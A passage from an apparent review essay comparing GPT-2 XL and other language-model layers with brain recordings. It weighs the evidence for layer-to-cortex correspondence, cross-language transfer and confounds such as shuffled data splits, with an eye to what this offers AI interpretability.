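The order could have a simpler cause than shared stages of processing. Since each embedding comes from the previous word's position, layer 1 contains little more than the previous word. By layer 48, the embedding has become a prediction of the current word, and for the predicted words that prediction is correct. Early layers might match the brain's response to the previous word, and late layers might match its response to the current word. The peaks would then come later for deeper layers even if nothing in the brain resembled the model's intermediate steps.

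Studies of language models alone make this plausible. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) cites earlier work that found that in models trained to predict the next token, deeper layers contain gradually less information about the current token and more about the next one.

The timing fits too. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same podcast recordings alongside magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Brain scores peaked about 300 milliseconds after a word began, and a new word typically began every 230 to 240 milliseconds. The response to the previous word should therefore peak roughly 60 milliseconds after the current word begins, and the response to the current word roughly 240 milliseconds later. This alone would spread the layers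 over about a quarter of a second, which is only half the spread in the temporal pole.

Azizpour and colleagues also showed that brain activity still reflects previous words. Adding the previous word's embedding to the encoding model improved its predictions at the moment the current word began. Adding the next word's embedding helped only about 250 milliseconds later, when listeners were usually already hearing that word. But lingering responses can't explain everything, because even after the researchers removed the influence of the eight preceding words, embeddings still predicted activity before a word began.

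Goldstein and colleagues tested the previous-word explanation with artificial layers. They blended the first and last layers' embeddings of each word in different proportions:

$$\tilde{x}_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\, x_1 + \alpha\, x_{48}$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from the first layer to the last. The researchers drew 46 blends at random from about 1,000, sorted them, placed them between the real first and last layers, and computed the lag-layer correlation, repeating this 10,000 times. The real layers produced a significantly higher correlation than the artificial ones ($p$ < 0.01).

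This rules out a straight-line blend, but the previous-word explanation doesn't require one. The artificial models share their first and last layers with GPT-2 XL, so their peaks start and finish at the same lags. The real layers differ from the artificial ones in how steadily their peaks move between those lags. GPT-2 XL could turn information about the previous word into a prediction of the current word along a curved path, and its peaks could then shift just as steadily.

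The words that GPT-2 XL failed to predict provide a better test, because its last layers then contain a wrong guess. If late layers peak late only because they contain the current word, the order of the peaks should weaken for these words. The order disappeared in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and weakened in the temporal pole, but hardly changed in the inferior frontal gyrus. This isn't conclusive, because a wrong guess can still resemble the right word, for example if both are nouns. But it is the study's best evidence that the order reflects more than a change of word.

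In the inferior frontal gyrus, the early layers matched brain activity best near the start of words that GPT-2 XL had predicted, but around 300 milliseconds into words it had not. This also counts against the simple explanation, because a lingering response to the previous word should not shift that far depending on whether the next word was predicted. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the brain may process surprising words for longer to correct its own prediction. They also acknowledge that contextual embeddings combine the preceding words with expectations about the next ones, which are hard to separate by timing alone.

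### How many observations are 48 layers?

Goldstein and colleagues report a p-value below one in a trillion for the inferior frontal gyrus. The calculation treats the 48 layers as independent observations, but neighbouring layers are very similar because each one only adds to the embedding it receives.

In the five-layer example, the correlation of 0.94 has a p-value of about 0.015. If each layer were replaced by a run of ten identical layers, the correlation would be 0.93, but the p-value would fall below $10^{-20}$ even though the 45 extra layers added no information.

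Goldstein and colleagues also shuffled the layer numbers 100,000 times and found that the shuffled correlations were almost never as strong as the real one. Shuffling doesn't solve the problem, because it scatters similar layers across the whole model. Peaks that change gradually from layer to layer will look more orderly than shuffled ones whether or not the brain follows the same sequence. A stricter test would compare the real peaks with ones that drift at random from each layer to the next, since such drift often produces a strong correlation with depth, either positive or negative.

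The correlation may still be real. A value of 0.85 would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level with as few as six independent observations. GPT-2 XL plausibly provides that many, but the study doesn't estimate the number.

A linear mixed model comes closer to an answer. This type of regression allows the relation between depth and lag to differ between electrodes and between patients, then tests whether there is still a relation on average, which there was ($p$ < 0.001). This result depends more on agreement across electrodes and patients than on the number of layers. But all the patients heard the same podcast, and the same embeddings went into every patient's regressions, so a peculiarity of that story or of GPT-2 XL could appear in every patient's results. The mixed model also estimates one effect of depth for all four areas together, so it doesn't establish the order in each area.

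Testing new listeners with a new text is a stronger check. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, using MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting embeddings from brain activity, and compared only nine layers per model, evenly spaced from 10 to 90 per cent of its depth. The correlation between lag and layer averaged 0.99 across nine models and was lowest for GPT-2 XL, at 0.85.

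Raugel and colleagues also found that the order depends on training and on the model's use of preceding words. It was absent in untrained models, so stacking layers is not enough to produce it. In a version of Llama 3.2, the correlation was 0.19 and not significant when the model had no context before each word, but 0.93 when it had 1,000 words of context. These results are good evidence against a purely statistical artefact, but they don't exclude a shift from the current word to the next, since a model without context can hardly predict the next word either. They also can't show whether the order occurs inside a single brain area, because MEG sensors pick up activity from much of the brain at once.

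### An order within areas, not between them

In the table, the best layer does not get deeper from the middle superior temporal gyrus towards the temporal pole and the inferior frontal gyrus, as it would if the map claim held here. Goldstein and colleagues describe such a trend as the naive expectation. The best layer is 22 for both the middle superior temporal gyrus and the temporal pole, but 17 for the anterior superior temporal gyrus between them.

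They also found no order within Broca's area. Its two main parts, BA44 and BA45, had average peaks at 155 and 152 milliseconds, a difference that is not significant. A Bayesian test gave moderate evidence for no difference, although electrodes covered only part of the inferior frontal gyrus.

The recordings show an order in time at one place in the brain. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a language area may work more like a recurrent network, which applies the same circuit repeatedly, than like a stack of separate layers. If so, the brain does over successive moments what GPT-2 XL does over successive layers. An overseer would then lose one of the hoped-for benefits, because knowing what a brain area does can't help to interpret the layers if they all correspond to that same area at different moments.

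Electrodes 5 or 10 millimetres apart could miss a finer arrangement, in which one small patch of cortex processes sounds and the next processes words. In *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such an arrangement during speech production in two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that had left them unable to speak intelligibly. Surgeons had implanted eight arrays in total, six in the motor cortex and two in the inferior frontal gyrus. Each was 3.2 millimetres square and had 64 electrodes. The participants tried to say about 20,400 sentences that they read on a screen, containing some 121,000 words and 394,000 phonemes, or speech sounds.

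For each array, Gadonneix and colleagues listed the ten electrodes whose activity they could best predict from phonemes, then did the same for syllables and for words. On average, 9.3 electrodes appeared on all three lists, compared with about 0.24 if each list were ten random picks from 64 electrodes. Arrays that were good for decoding phonemes also tended to be good for decoding words. The same groups of neurons carried several levels at once, rather than each level having its own patch.

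The lists might overlap for less interesting reasons. An electrode with a clean signal will rank highly for any feature, and phonemes, syllables and words are hard to separate because each word consists of the smaller units. Gadonneix and colleagues acknowledge this nesting and the limited coverage of their arrays. The inferior frontal gyrus responded much more weakly than the motor cortex, so the study offers little detail about the area where the podcast study had most electrodes. Speaking also reverses the sequence of listening. Information about a word appeared before information about its phonemes, because speakers choose a word before they pronounce it.

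The neural pattern for each word also changed over time. A decoder trained on activity one second before a word began failed on activity one second after, even though both periods contained information about the same word. Azizpour and colleagues found similarly changing patterns in listeners. The brain therefore has no single, stable pattern for a word to compare with a model layer, and a layer that matches the pattern at one moment may not match it half a second later.

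### Putting names to the layers

Goldstein and colleagues also tried a hierarchy that people can read. They described every word in the podcast at four levels that linguists traditionally distinguish:

- **Phonemes:** 33 yes-or-no properties of each speech sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate.
- **Morphemes:** the smallest units of meaning, of which the podcast contains 1,042.
- **Syntax:** the part of speech of the word and of related words in the sentence.
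- **Semantics:** 96 numbers per word from spaCy, a standard language-processing program.

They reduced each description to 50 dimensions and ran the same regressions. The four levels predicted brain activity, but less well than GPT-2 XL did, and their peaks showed no significant order in time.

The timing comparison is uneven because a correlation across four levels has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, whereas GPT-2 XL had 48 layers. The semantic level isn't fully readable either, since its 96 numbers come from a trained neural network. Goldstein and colleagues accept that other versions of the four levels might do better, perhaps even better than language models. So far, though, the description that best matched the brain is the one people can't read, so a close match with the brain doesn't show that the concepts in a layer are easy to name.

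It is also doubtful that the layers themselves can be labelled with linguistic levels. Goldstein and colleagues cite well-known work suggesting that deeper layers encode more abstract linguistic features, but they also cite contrary evidence. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend found that context length can change which layers handle which features, and Lioubashevski and colleagues showed that a layer's function can depend on the input. In *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026) compared the podcast recordings with Whisper, a speech recognition model, and tested their predictions on whole stretches of audio kept out of training. Whisper's early layers best fitted activity before and at the start of a word, and its middle layers best fitted activity afterwards. They describe this only as a difference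 between layers because they had not isolated any linguistic level.

The lag-layer correlation can't show what each number in an embedding represents. Rotating all of a layer's embeddings would turn each of the 1,600 numbers into a mixture of the old ones. The 50 main directions would rotate too, so the regression would make exactly the same predictions and the layer would peak at the same lag. The correlation is therefore the same whether a single number tracks deception or all 1,600 track it weakly.

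Layer depth gives an overseer a rough idea of where to look in a model. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* found that early layers represent the individual word and deep layers more of the surrounding passage. It describes the choice of layer as "a dial between 'which word' and 'which passage'". Researchers had already seen much of this pattern by examining language models directly, without brain recordings. An overseer who knows that a deep layer contains information about the passage still can't tell from that whether the model represents the passage as a joke, a threat or a lie.

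## Layer depth and the map of the cortex in three languages

The map claim is that deeper layers best predict areas further from the auditory cortex. The podcast study had electrodes in only four language areas, too few to test this properly, so researchers have mostly tested it with fMRI. In one of the earliest fMRI studies, a brain area's position corresponded to how much preceding text the model received, and hardly at all to layer depth.

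### Context, forecasts and the first maps

In *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI* (2018), Jain and Huth replaced static embeddings with the internal states of a small language model. The model was a three-layer LSTM, a type of network that processes one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Six people had listened to 11 stories containing about 23,800 words. Jain and Huth computed each word's embedding with 0 to 19 preceding words and fitted a separate encoding model for each of the 60 combinations of layer and context length.

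More context improved the predictions in every layer, up to about 10 to 15 words. To check that the content of the context mattered, the researchers replaced the LSTM's context with random words in one test, and with the context from another occurrence of the same word in a second test. Both changes made the predictions worse.

The best context length also varied across the cortex. Short contexts worked best for the auditory cortex and long ones for most higher-level language areas, although short contexts also worked best for parts of Broca's area and the left temporo-parietal junction. The result for the auditory cortex agrees with the experiment by Lerner and colleagues, in which that area responded reliably even to a scrambled story.

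Layer depth showed almost no correspondence with the hierarchy of the cortex. For most voxels, all three layers predicted activity about equally well. Layers 1 and 3 did slightly better in the auditory cortex, and layer 2 did slightly better in areas that process meaning. If depth matched the hierarchy, layer 3 would have best predicted activity in the highest areas. Networks trained to recognise images had shown a much clearer correspondence between depth and the visual areas of the brain.

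Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, looked for a gradient in a far larger group of 304 people, who heard an average of 26 minutes of stories each. They wanted to test predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input at several levels, from sounds to meanings. They began with an ordinary encoding model based on layer 8 of a 12-layer version of GPT-2. Then they added a "forecast window" made up of GPT-2's embeddings of seven consecutive words, the last of them $d$ words ahead of the current one, and measured the gain in brain score:

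$$F^{(d)} = R(X \oplus \tilde{X}^{(d)}) - R(X)$$

Here $X$ is the embedding of the current word, $\tilde{X}^{(d)}$ is the forecast window, $\oplus$ joins the two lists, and $R$ is the brain score. The score rose most, by 23 per cent, at $d = 8$, about three seconds ahead. The forecast distance with the largest gain was 0.9 words longer in the inferior frontal gyrus than in the anterior superior temporal sulcus, which is closer to the auditory cortex.

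Caucheteux and colleagues then varied the layer that supplied the embeddings. In the angular gyrus, a parietal area involved in meaning, the layer with the largest gain was on average 2.5 layers deeper than in Heschl's gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex. They describe such differences as small on average but highly significant.

This gradient runs in the direction that the map claim predicts, but it concerns the layer whose forecasts add most to an encoding model, which may not be the layer that best predicts an area on its own. The gain also may not reflect prediction by the brain. GPT-2's embedding of a word eight places ahead depends on all the text before it, including the current word, so the forecast window also gives the regression more information about what the listener is hearing now. The gains were smaller but similar when GPT-2 generated the upcoming words itself.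 That control has the same ambiguity, because embeddings of generated words also carry information about the current one.

### One story, three languages and 416 regions

Other researchers have matched layers to brain areas directly. Kumar and colleagues (2024) used BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, so its embeddings depend on later words as well as earlier ones. They reported that its middle layers best predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex, while deeper layers best predicted activity in the angular gyrus and parts of the temporal and frontal lobes. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a map appears consistently in different languages.

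Yang and colleagues used existing brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language: 49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. Each version lasts a little over an hour and a half, and the scans came in nine runs of about ten minutes. The main language model was multilingual BERT, a single 12-layer network trained on text in many languages. They divided the brain into 400 cortical regions and 16 deeper ones and averaged the activity within each. They fitted the encoding models to eight runs, tested them on the ninth, and repeated this until they had tested on every run.

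To compare two layers in one region, they subtracted each listener's brain score for one layer from the score for the other. If the two layers are interchangeable, the sign of each difference is arbitrary. So they flipped the signs at random many times and counted how often the resulting average was as large as the real one. They did this for every pair of layers and corrected for testing 416 regions at once.

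For most pairs of layers, the majority of regions showed no significant difference. Mandarin was a partial exception, as layers 5 and 6 differed from layers 10 to 12 in a small set of regions. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on the English recordings with two models that read only from left to right:

| Model | Layers | Pairs of layers | Pairs with no differing region | Most regions differing in any pair |
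|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 66 | 61 | 1 of 416 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 496 | 374 | 58 of 416 |

Mistral's largest difference was between layers 1 and 14. The best-predicted regions did not move steadily from sensory to higher areas in either model as the layers got deeper.

The layers differ despite their similar scores. In multilingual BERT, embeddings became steadily less alike the further apart two layers were. Yang and colleagues suggest that the regression relies on information that persists across layers, especially about word meaning, while other parts of the embedding change.

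They also mapped which layer scored highest in each region. Early layers did best in the posterior superior temporal gyrus for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English, and in the occipital lobe, which mainly handles vision, for French. A map like this shows some pattern even when there is no real relationship between layers and regions, because each region must have a highest-scoring layer, however small its lead.

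To test how stable the preferences were, Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 new samples of listeners from the original group, allowing repeats, and recorded which layer won in each region. The most frequent winner matched the original preferred layer in 92.1 per cent of regions for English, 91.3 per cent for French and 88.5 per cent for Mandarin. They take this as evidence that the preferences are highly reproducible, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the new samples contain the same people, which favours the original winner. The original layer would also count as a match if it won only 15 per cent of the samples, as long as each of the other eleven layers won fewer.

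The comparison between languages is more informative. Regions with a stable preference in one language were no more likely than other regions to have one in another language, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.022. If all brains and multilingual BERT shared a hierarchy, there should have been some agreement between the languages.

### Embeddings without context

If deeper layers match higher areas because they combine words into larger meanings, contextual embeddings should predict the brain better than static ones. Yang and colleagues tested this with FastText, a set of static embeddings, and with multilingual BERT's own input embeddings, which exist before any layer has mixed in context. These are the average scores for English listeners across all 416 regions:

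| Embedding | Context | Mean brain score |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | none | 0.0197 |
| Multilingual BERT, input | none | 0.0157 |
| Multilingual BERT, layer 12 | current sentence | 0.0141 |

FastText also had a higher average than multilingual BERT in Mandarin and French. This comparison is uneven because the two models differ in training data, in how they split words and in embedding size (300 numbers versus 768). Comparing the input embeddings and layer 12 within multilingual BERT is fairer. According to the paper's discussion section, layer 12 did better, but the averages in its supplement are higher for the input embeddings. No single region showed a significant difference.

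Another analysis found a contribution from context. Yang and colleagues fitted a joint encoding model to the input embeddings and layer 12 together, then calculated how much each added to the other:

$$U_{12} = R^2_{\text{joint}} - R^2_{0}, \qquad U_{0} = R^2_{\text{joint}} - R^2_{12}$$

$R^2$ is the share of variance explained, and the subscripts 0 and 12 stand for the input embeddings and layer 12. Layer 12 added significant information in 46 regions, and the input embeddings in none. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $U_{12} - U_0 = R^2_{12} - R^2_0$, so by this measure layer 12 should be the better predictor in those 46 regions, even though it did slightly worse on average across the brain. Those 46 regions did not cluster in the areas researchers expect to be most sensitive to context.

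These results seem to conflict with those of Jain and Huth, who found that contextual embeddings did better in nearly every brain area. Yang and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because *The Little Prince* has simple grammar and a straightforward plot, so the meanings of individual words may account for most of what fMRI can detect. They acknowledge that they can't test this with one story.

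### What the three-language study could have missed

The brain scores in this study are so low that small differences between layers are hard to detect. A correlation of 0.0141 corresponds to about 0.02 per cent of the variance, and without a noise ceiling it isn't clear how much a perfect model would explain.

One of the study's checks indicates roughly how sensitive its test was. When Yang and colleagues replaced their fixed model of the blood response with a more flexible one, the average score for layer 12 fell by almost half, from 0.0141 to 0.0076, but the change was significant in only 46 of the 416 regions. The gap of about 10 per cent between multilingual BERT's input embeddings and layer 12 was not significant in any region. Differences between neighbouring layers are easier to detect because their scores tend to rise and fall together across listeners, but the test could still have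 missed a modest gradient. The results therefore count against a large shift in preferred layers across the cortex, but are compatible with a slight one like that found by Caucheteux and colleagues.

Averaging over each region may have hidden some of the signal, because differences between neighbouring voxels cancel out if different layers predict them best. The regions also have the same boundaries in everyone, although the exact position of the language areas varies between people. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, analysed the same recordings voxel by voxel within the language areas. Multilingual BERT's average score for English listeners was 0.172, about twelve times the whole-brain average in the study by Yang and colleagues. Leaving out the rest of the brain explains part of the gap, but even the best of the large networks Yang and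 colleagues examined reached only 0.038. Averaging can't fully explain the missing map, though, because Jain and Huth also analysed individual voxels and found little difference between layers.

The short context is another possible cause. Multilingual BERT received only the current sentence, on average 15 words, so even its deepest layer could not represent a plot that ran across sentences. There was therefore little reason to expect one layer to match better than another in areas that respond to longer stretches of the story.

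But long contexts can also create a false map. Antonello and colleagues found that an embedding computed from up to 512 tokens contains indirect information about how long ago the story began, because near the start there is less text to draw on. Activity in some voxels drifts during the first minute or so of a scan, partly for technical reasons, and an encoding model can learn to predict this drift from the embeddings. The effect inflated brain scores by up to 20 per cent, mostly in early auditory cortex and most strongly for early layers. A study that doesn't correct for it could find that early layers match the auditory cortex even if they have no special relation to hearing. Antonello and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the first 100 seconds of each test story.

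Multilingual BERT is also an old model, and an unusual choice because it reads text in both directions, while a listener can't hear the end of a sentence in advance. The results for GPT-2, which reads only from left to right, show that reading in both directions isn't what flattens the differences between layers. Mistral, the largest model tested, showed more differences between layers, so it remains an open question whether layer depth maps more clearly onto the cortex in larger models.

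Other work on the same recordings does find differences between layers. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (Lei, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 language models with the Mandarin listeners' recordings and found that middle layers usually predicted brain activity best. This alone doesn't support the map claim, which requires the best layer to differ between brain areas.

Guo and colleagues also found a peak in the middle layers, but its position depended on the language. In XLM-R, a multilingual model with 24 layers, the peak was at layer 15 for English and French and layer 18 for Chinese. The model splits a Chinese word into 2.4 tokens on average and an English word into 1.4, so it may need more layers to combine the tokens of a Chinese word. When a statistical model accounted for the number of tokens per word, the shift fell from 1.8 layers to 0.7. Guo and colleagues treat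 this reduction as an upper limit on the effect of tokens, because Chinese words may also carry more information. If the position of the peak depends even partly on how text is split into tokens, a layer's number does not reliably identify a stage of processing in the brain.

The slowness of fMRI raises a deeper objection. In *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025) recorded people listening to audiobooks with methods fast enough to follow changes over time. The neural pattern carrying each feature of speech kept changing, and it moved across the brain more slowly for abstract features than for sensory ones. A single fMRI image adds these successive patterns together. If an area passes through several stages of processing within a second, every layer may predict the combined response about equally well. The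 flat fMRI results would then be consistent with the ordered peaks that Goldstein and colleagues found inside individual areas. This explanation preserves the claim that layer depth matches the timing of processing, but abandons the claim that it matches location in the cortex.

### Windows inside the language network

The window claim might still hold if areas differ in how much preceding language affects their responses. Lerner and colleagues' hierarchy runs from the auditory cortex to the medial prefrontal cortex, and the language network occupies only part of that range. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* attributes connecting sentences into a coherent text to regions outside this network. Researchers disagree about whether the network also has a hierarchy within it.

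In *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows*, Blank and Fedorenko (2020) argued that the language areas do not form a hierarchy among themselves. They repeated the scrambled-story experiment, but first used a separate task to locate the language areas in each listener's brain. The temporal and frontal language areas all responded to the structure of both words and sentences, and the pattern did not differ between them. On this account, the whole language network is a single stage in a larger hierarchy.

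Regev, Casto and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Neural populations in the language network differ in the size of their temporal receptive windows*. They recorded from inside the skulls of 22 patients and compared responses to sentences with responses to degraded versions, such as lists of unconnected words. They found three types of response, with windows of about one, four and six words.

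The two findings are compatible, because Regev and colleagues found the three response types interleaved throughout the language network. An fMRI voxel or region would contain a mixture of them, and areas with similar mixtures would appear to have equal windows. The window claim could then be true of small groups of neurons even though the map claim fails for whole areas. Testing this would require comparing model layers with each response type separately.

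Such a test could vary the context directly instead of relying on layer depth. *Probing Brain Context-Sensitivity with Masked-Attention Generation* (2023) does this with the English recordings of *The Little Prince*. It limits how far back GPT-2's attention can reach and maps the largest context to which each brain region is sensitive. This estimates each region's context window without assuming that deeper layers use longer contexts.

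Models and brains also handle long contexts differently. A model like GPT-2 has all the text in its context available at once, whereas a listener hears each word once and has to rely on memory for what came before.

Tikochinski, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) examined this difference in *Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks*, using fMRI recordings of 219 people. Language models predicted brain activity well only with contexts of up to a few dozen words. Combining a short context with a running summary of the earlier story improved predictions in higher areas that integrate information over long periods. This suggests that these areas may depend on an accumulated summary, which has no direct counterpart in any layer of a standard language model.

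A high brain score also doesn't show how long an area's window is. In Yang and colleagues' English results, the default mode network scored highest of seven large cortical networks at every layer. This network includes medial prefrontal areas, where Lerner and colleagues found reliable responses only to the intact story. Embeddings limited to one sentence can evidently predict part of the activity there, even though the full response depends on much more context.

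### Encoding models that transfer between languages

The content of the match carries over between languages much better than the order of the layers does. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025; published in full in *Nature Neuroscience*, November 2026) is the widest test. It combined existing fMRI recordings for 12 languages with new ones for 9 more and focused on the language network.

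The researchers start with a standard encoding study. For example, they fit a regression that predicts the brain activity of English listeners from a multilingual model's embeddings of an English text. They then feed the same model a text in another language and use its embeddings to predict the brain activity of people who speak that language, without refitting the regression on any of their recordings.

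Predictions can transfer from one language to another only if the language model represents similar content in similar ways whatever the language, and speakers' brains respond to that content in similar ways. The predictions did transfer to languages that the encoding models had not been fitted on. *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents this as evidence that brains may represent meaning in much the same way across languages.

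Successful transfer doesn't require the layers to match stages in the brain, because a single layer is enough to fit and test the encoding model. The result would be the same if the brain had no hierarchy. Shared content can therefore be robust even where a shared layer order is not.

The evidence for shared content has its own limits. Guo and colleagues point out that the new part of the study had only two or three participants per language and about 4.5 minutes of speech, and that all the models were multilingual. A model trained on many languages at once has more reason to represent them in a common way. In their own study, models trained mainly on one language did much worse on others. The table gives brain scores divided by the noise ceiling:

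| Model | Main training language | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | English | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| XLM-R | multilingual | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 have similar designs and the same number of parameters, so the reversal is good evidence that the training text strongly affects the match. It also counts against the strongest form of the convergence argument, that capable learners reach the same representations whatever data they learn from. The comparison covers only three languages, and a different institution collected the brain scans for each, so differences between scanners could explain some of the variation.

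Transfer was also incomplete. Encoding models that Guo and colleagues fitted to English listeners kept 73 per cent of their usual performance for French listeners and 52 per cent for Chinese listeners. Differences between languages had about 2.3 times as much effect in the inferior frontal gyrus, which is important for grammar, as in the posterior temporal lobe, which is more closely tied to word meaning. This suggests that meaning transfers better than grammar, though with only three languages, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

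Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) found in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* that models trained independently on different languages have similar embeddings, especially in the middle layers. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis better than transfer through a single multilingual model does, although texts in different languages describe many of the same things and are often translations of one another.

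Bilingual people allow a closer test of how much languages share, because the same brain processes both. The Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) describes an fMRI study in which English-Chinese bilinguals read stories in each language. Their brains represented meaning in largely the same way in both, but with finer, systematic differences between the languages. Broad agreement of this kind might help an overseer tell whether a model is representing a promise or a recipe. Telling a sincere promise from an insincere one depends on finer distinctions, and successful transfer between languages doesn't show that models and brains share those.

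## Simpler explanations of the match

A regression can predict brain activity from a language model's embeddings without using anything that requires understanding language. The embeddings also reflect a sentence's length, its position in a passage and which passage it comes from, and brain activity can vary with all of these. Several re-analyses measure how much of the brain score remains after controlling for such properties.

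Much of the dispute concerns one influential study. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings and found that GPT-2 XL explained all of the explainable variance in one of them. They suggested that the brain, like GPT-2 XL, may be optimised to predict the next word. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, re-analysed the same recordings:

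| Data set | Method | People | Material | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, experiment 1 | fMRI | 9 | 96 short written passages | 384 sentences |
| Pereira, experiment 2 | fMRI | 6 | 72 short written passages | 243 sentences |
| Fedorenko | ECoG | 5 | 52 unconnected written sentences | 416 words |
| Blank | fMRI | 5 | 8 spoken stories | 1,317 images |

### How neighbouring sentences leak into the test

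Schrimpf and colleagues divided their data with a shuffled split, which assigns observations to the training or test set at random. A sentence from the middle of a passage could therefore be in the test set while the sentences just before and after it were in the training set.

This causes trouble because successive fMRI images resemble each other, and so do a model's embeddings of successive sentences, which share a topic and much of their preceding text. The regression can learn that activity was high during a particular passage and predict high activity for the missing sentence.

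Suppose three passages have three sentences each, and one voxel responds to them as follows:

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The only predictors are three labels, one for each passage. If the test set contains the second sentence of each passage, a regression with a negligible penalty predicts the average value of the passage's other two sentences, which is 5.5, 2.5 and 8.5 for the three passages. The actual values are 7, 1 and 9, so the brain score is 0.96, even though the labels contain no information about the words.

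Now suppose the researcher holds out all of passage C. Its label never occurs in the training data, so the regression can't learn a weight for it. The regression then predicts 4, the average of passages A and B, for all three sentences, and the labels no longer improve its predictions. A split that keeps neighbouring observations together like this is called contiguous.

Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor much like these labels, except that it gave nearby sentences in a passage more similar values. With shuffled splits, it outperformed GPT-2 XL in both Pereira experiments and accounted for 82 and 63 per cent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. For the Blank stories, it explained about 104 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL. For the Fedorenko recordings, it accounted for a smaller share of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained, 57 per cent, perhaps because ECoG signals change faster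 than fMRI signals.

These figures do not prove that most of the score came from slow drift. Brain areas that process meaning may respond differently to a passage about cooking than to one about law, and a passage label would capture that difference too. With a shuffled split, researchers can't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of drift.

The type of split also changed which layers scored highest. On the Pereira data, the middle layers of GPT-2 XL did worst with shuffled splits, behind the early and late layers, but did best with contiguous splits. The layer scores from the two types of split had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two Pereira experiments, so shuffling almost reversed the ranking of the layers. The correlation was 0.62 on the Fedorenko data. No comparison was possible on the Blank data, because GPT-2 XL predicted no brain region better than chance with contiguous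 splits.

### Why untrained models score above chance

Schrimpf and colleagues also found that untrained models, whose weights are still random, predicted brain activity surprisingly well. This led to speculation that the models' design makes their computations resemble the brain's even before training.

For the Pereira data, Feghhi and colleagues traced the untrained model's score to the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in its passage. They represented each sentence by adding up the embeddings of its tokens. A standard operation in GPT-2's first layer turns random numbers centred on zero into numbers that are positive on average, so the sum grows with the length of the sentence. GPT-2 also adds a list of numbers to each token that depends on the token's position. Even when random, these lists make sentences in the same position resemble one another.

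The two properties accounted for 98 per cent of the variance that the untrained model explained in the first experiment and all of it in the second. Adding the untrained embeddings to them did not significantly improve the prediction of any voxel after correction for multiple tests. On the Fedorenko data, a word's position in its sentence likewise accounted for what the untrained model explained. The untrained scores in these data are therefore no evidence that the model's design itself is brain-like.

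### How much word meanings explain

For the trained GPT-2 XL, Feghhi and colleagues added features from simple to complex and calculated how much of the model's score each set could account for:

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple + model}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}$$

If the simple features and the model's embeddings each explain 3 per cent of the variance, and together they explain 3.6 per cent, the embeddings add only 0.6 points to the simple features. The simple features then account for 80 per cent of the model's score. The results for the Pereira data were:

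| Features, each row adding to the one above | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Embeddings for the sense of each word | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The static embeddings came from a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2 XL, and from text in which the researchers had replaced pronouns with the nouns they referred to. But the older GloVe embeddings did about as well, even with the pronouns left in. On the Fedorenko data, word position alone accounted for 82 per cent of the trained model's score.

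The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the second. Feghhi and colleagues made the sentence-structure features by averaging GPT-2 XL's own embeddings over 100 sentences with the same grammar, so this row partly uses the model to explain itself. The percentages are also shares of a small total, since GPT-2 XL alone explained only 3.2 and 3.7 per cent of the variance.

Static embeddings contain information about meaning, so brains and language models could still share real content. These results suggest that much of this content concerns which words occur, and little of it concerns how they combine. An overseer usually needs to know how they combine. For example, "the guard fooled the thief" and "the thief fooled the guard" contain the same words, so adding up the static embeddings gives the same result for both.

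### Which results the criticisms reach

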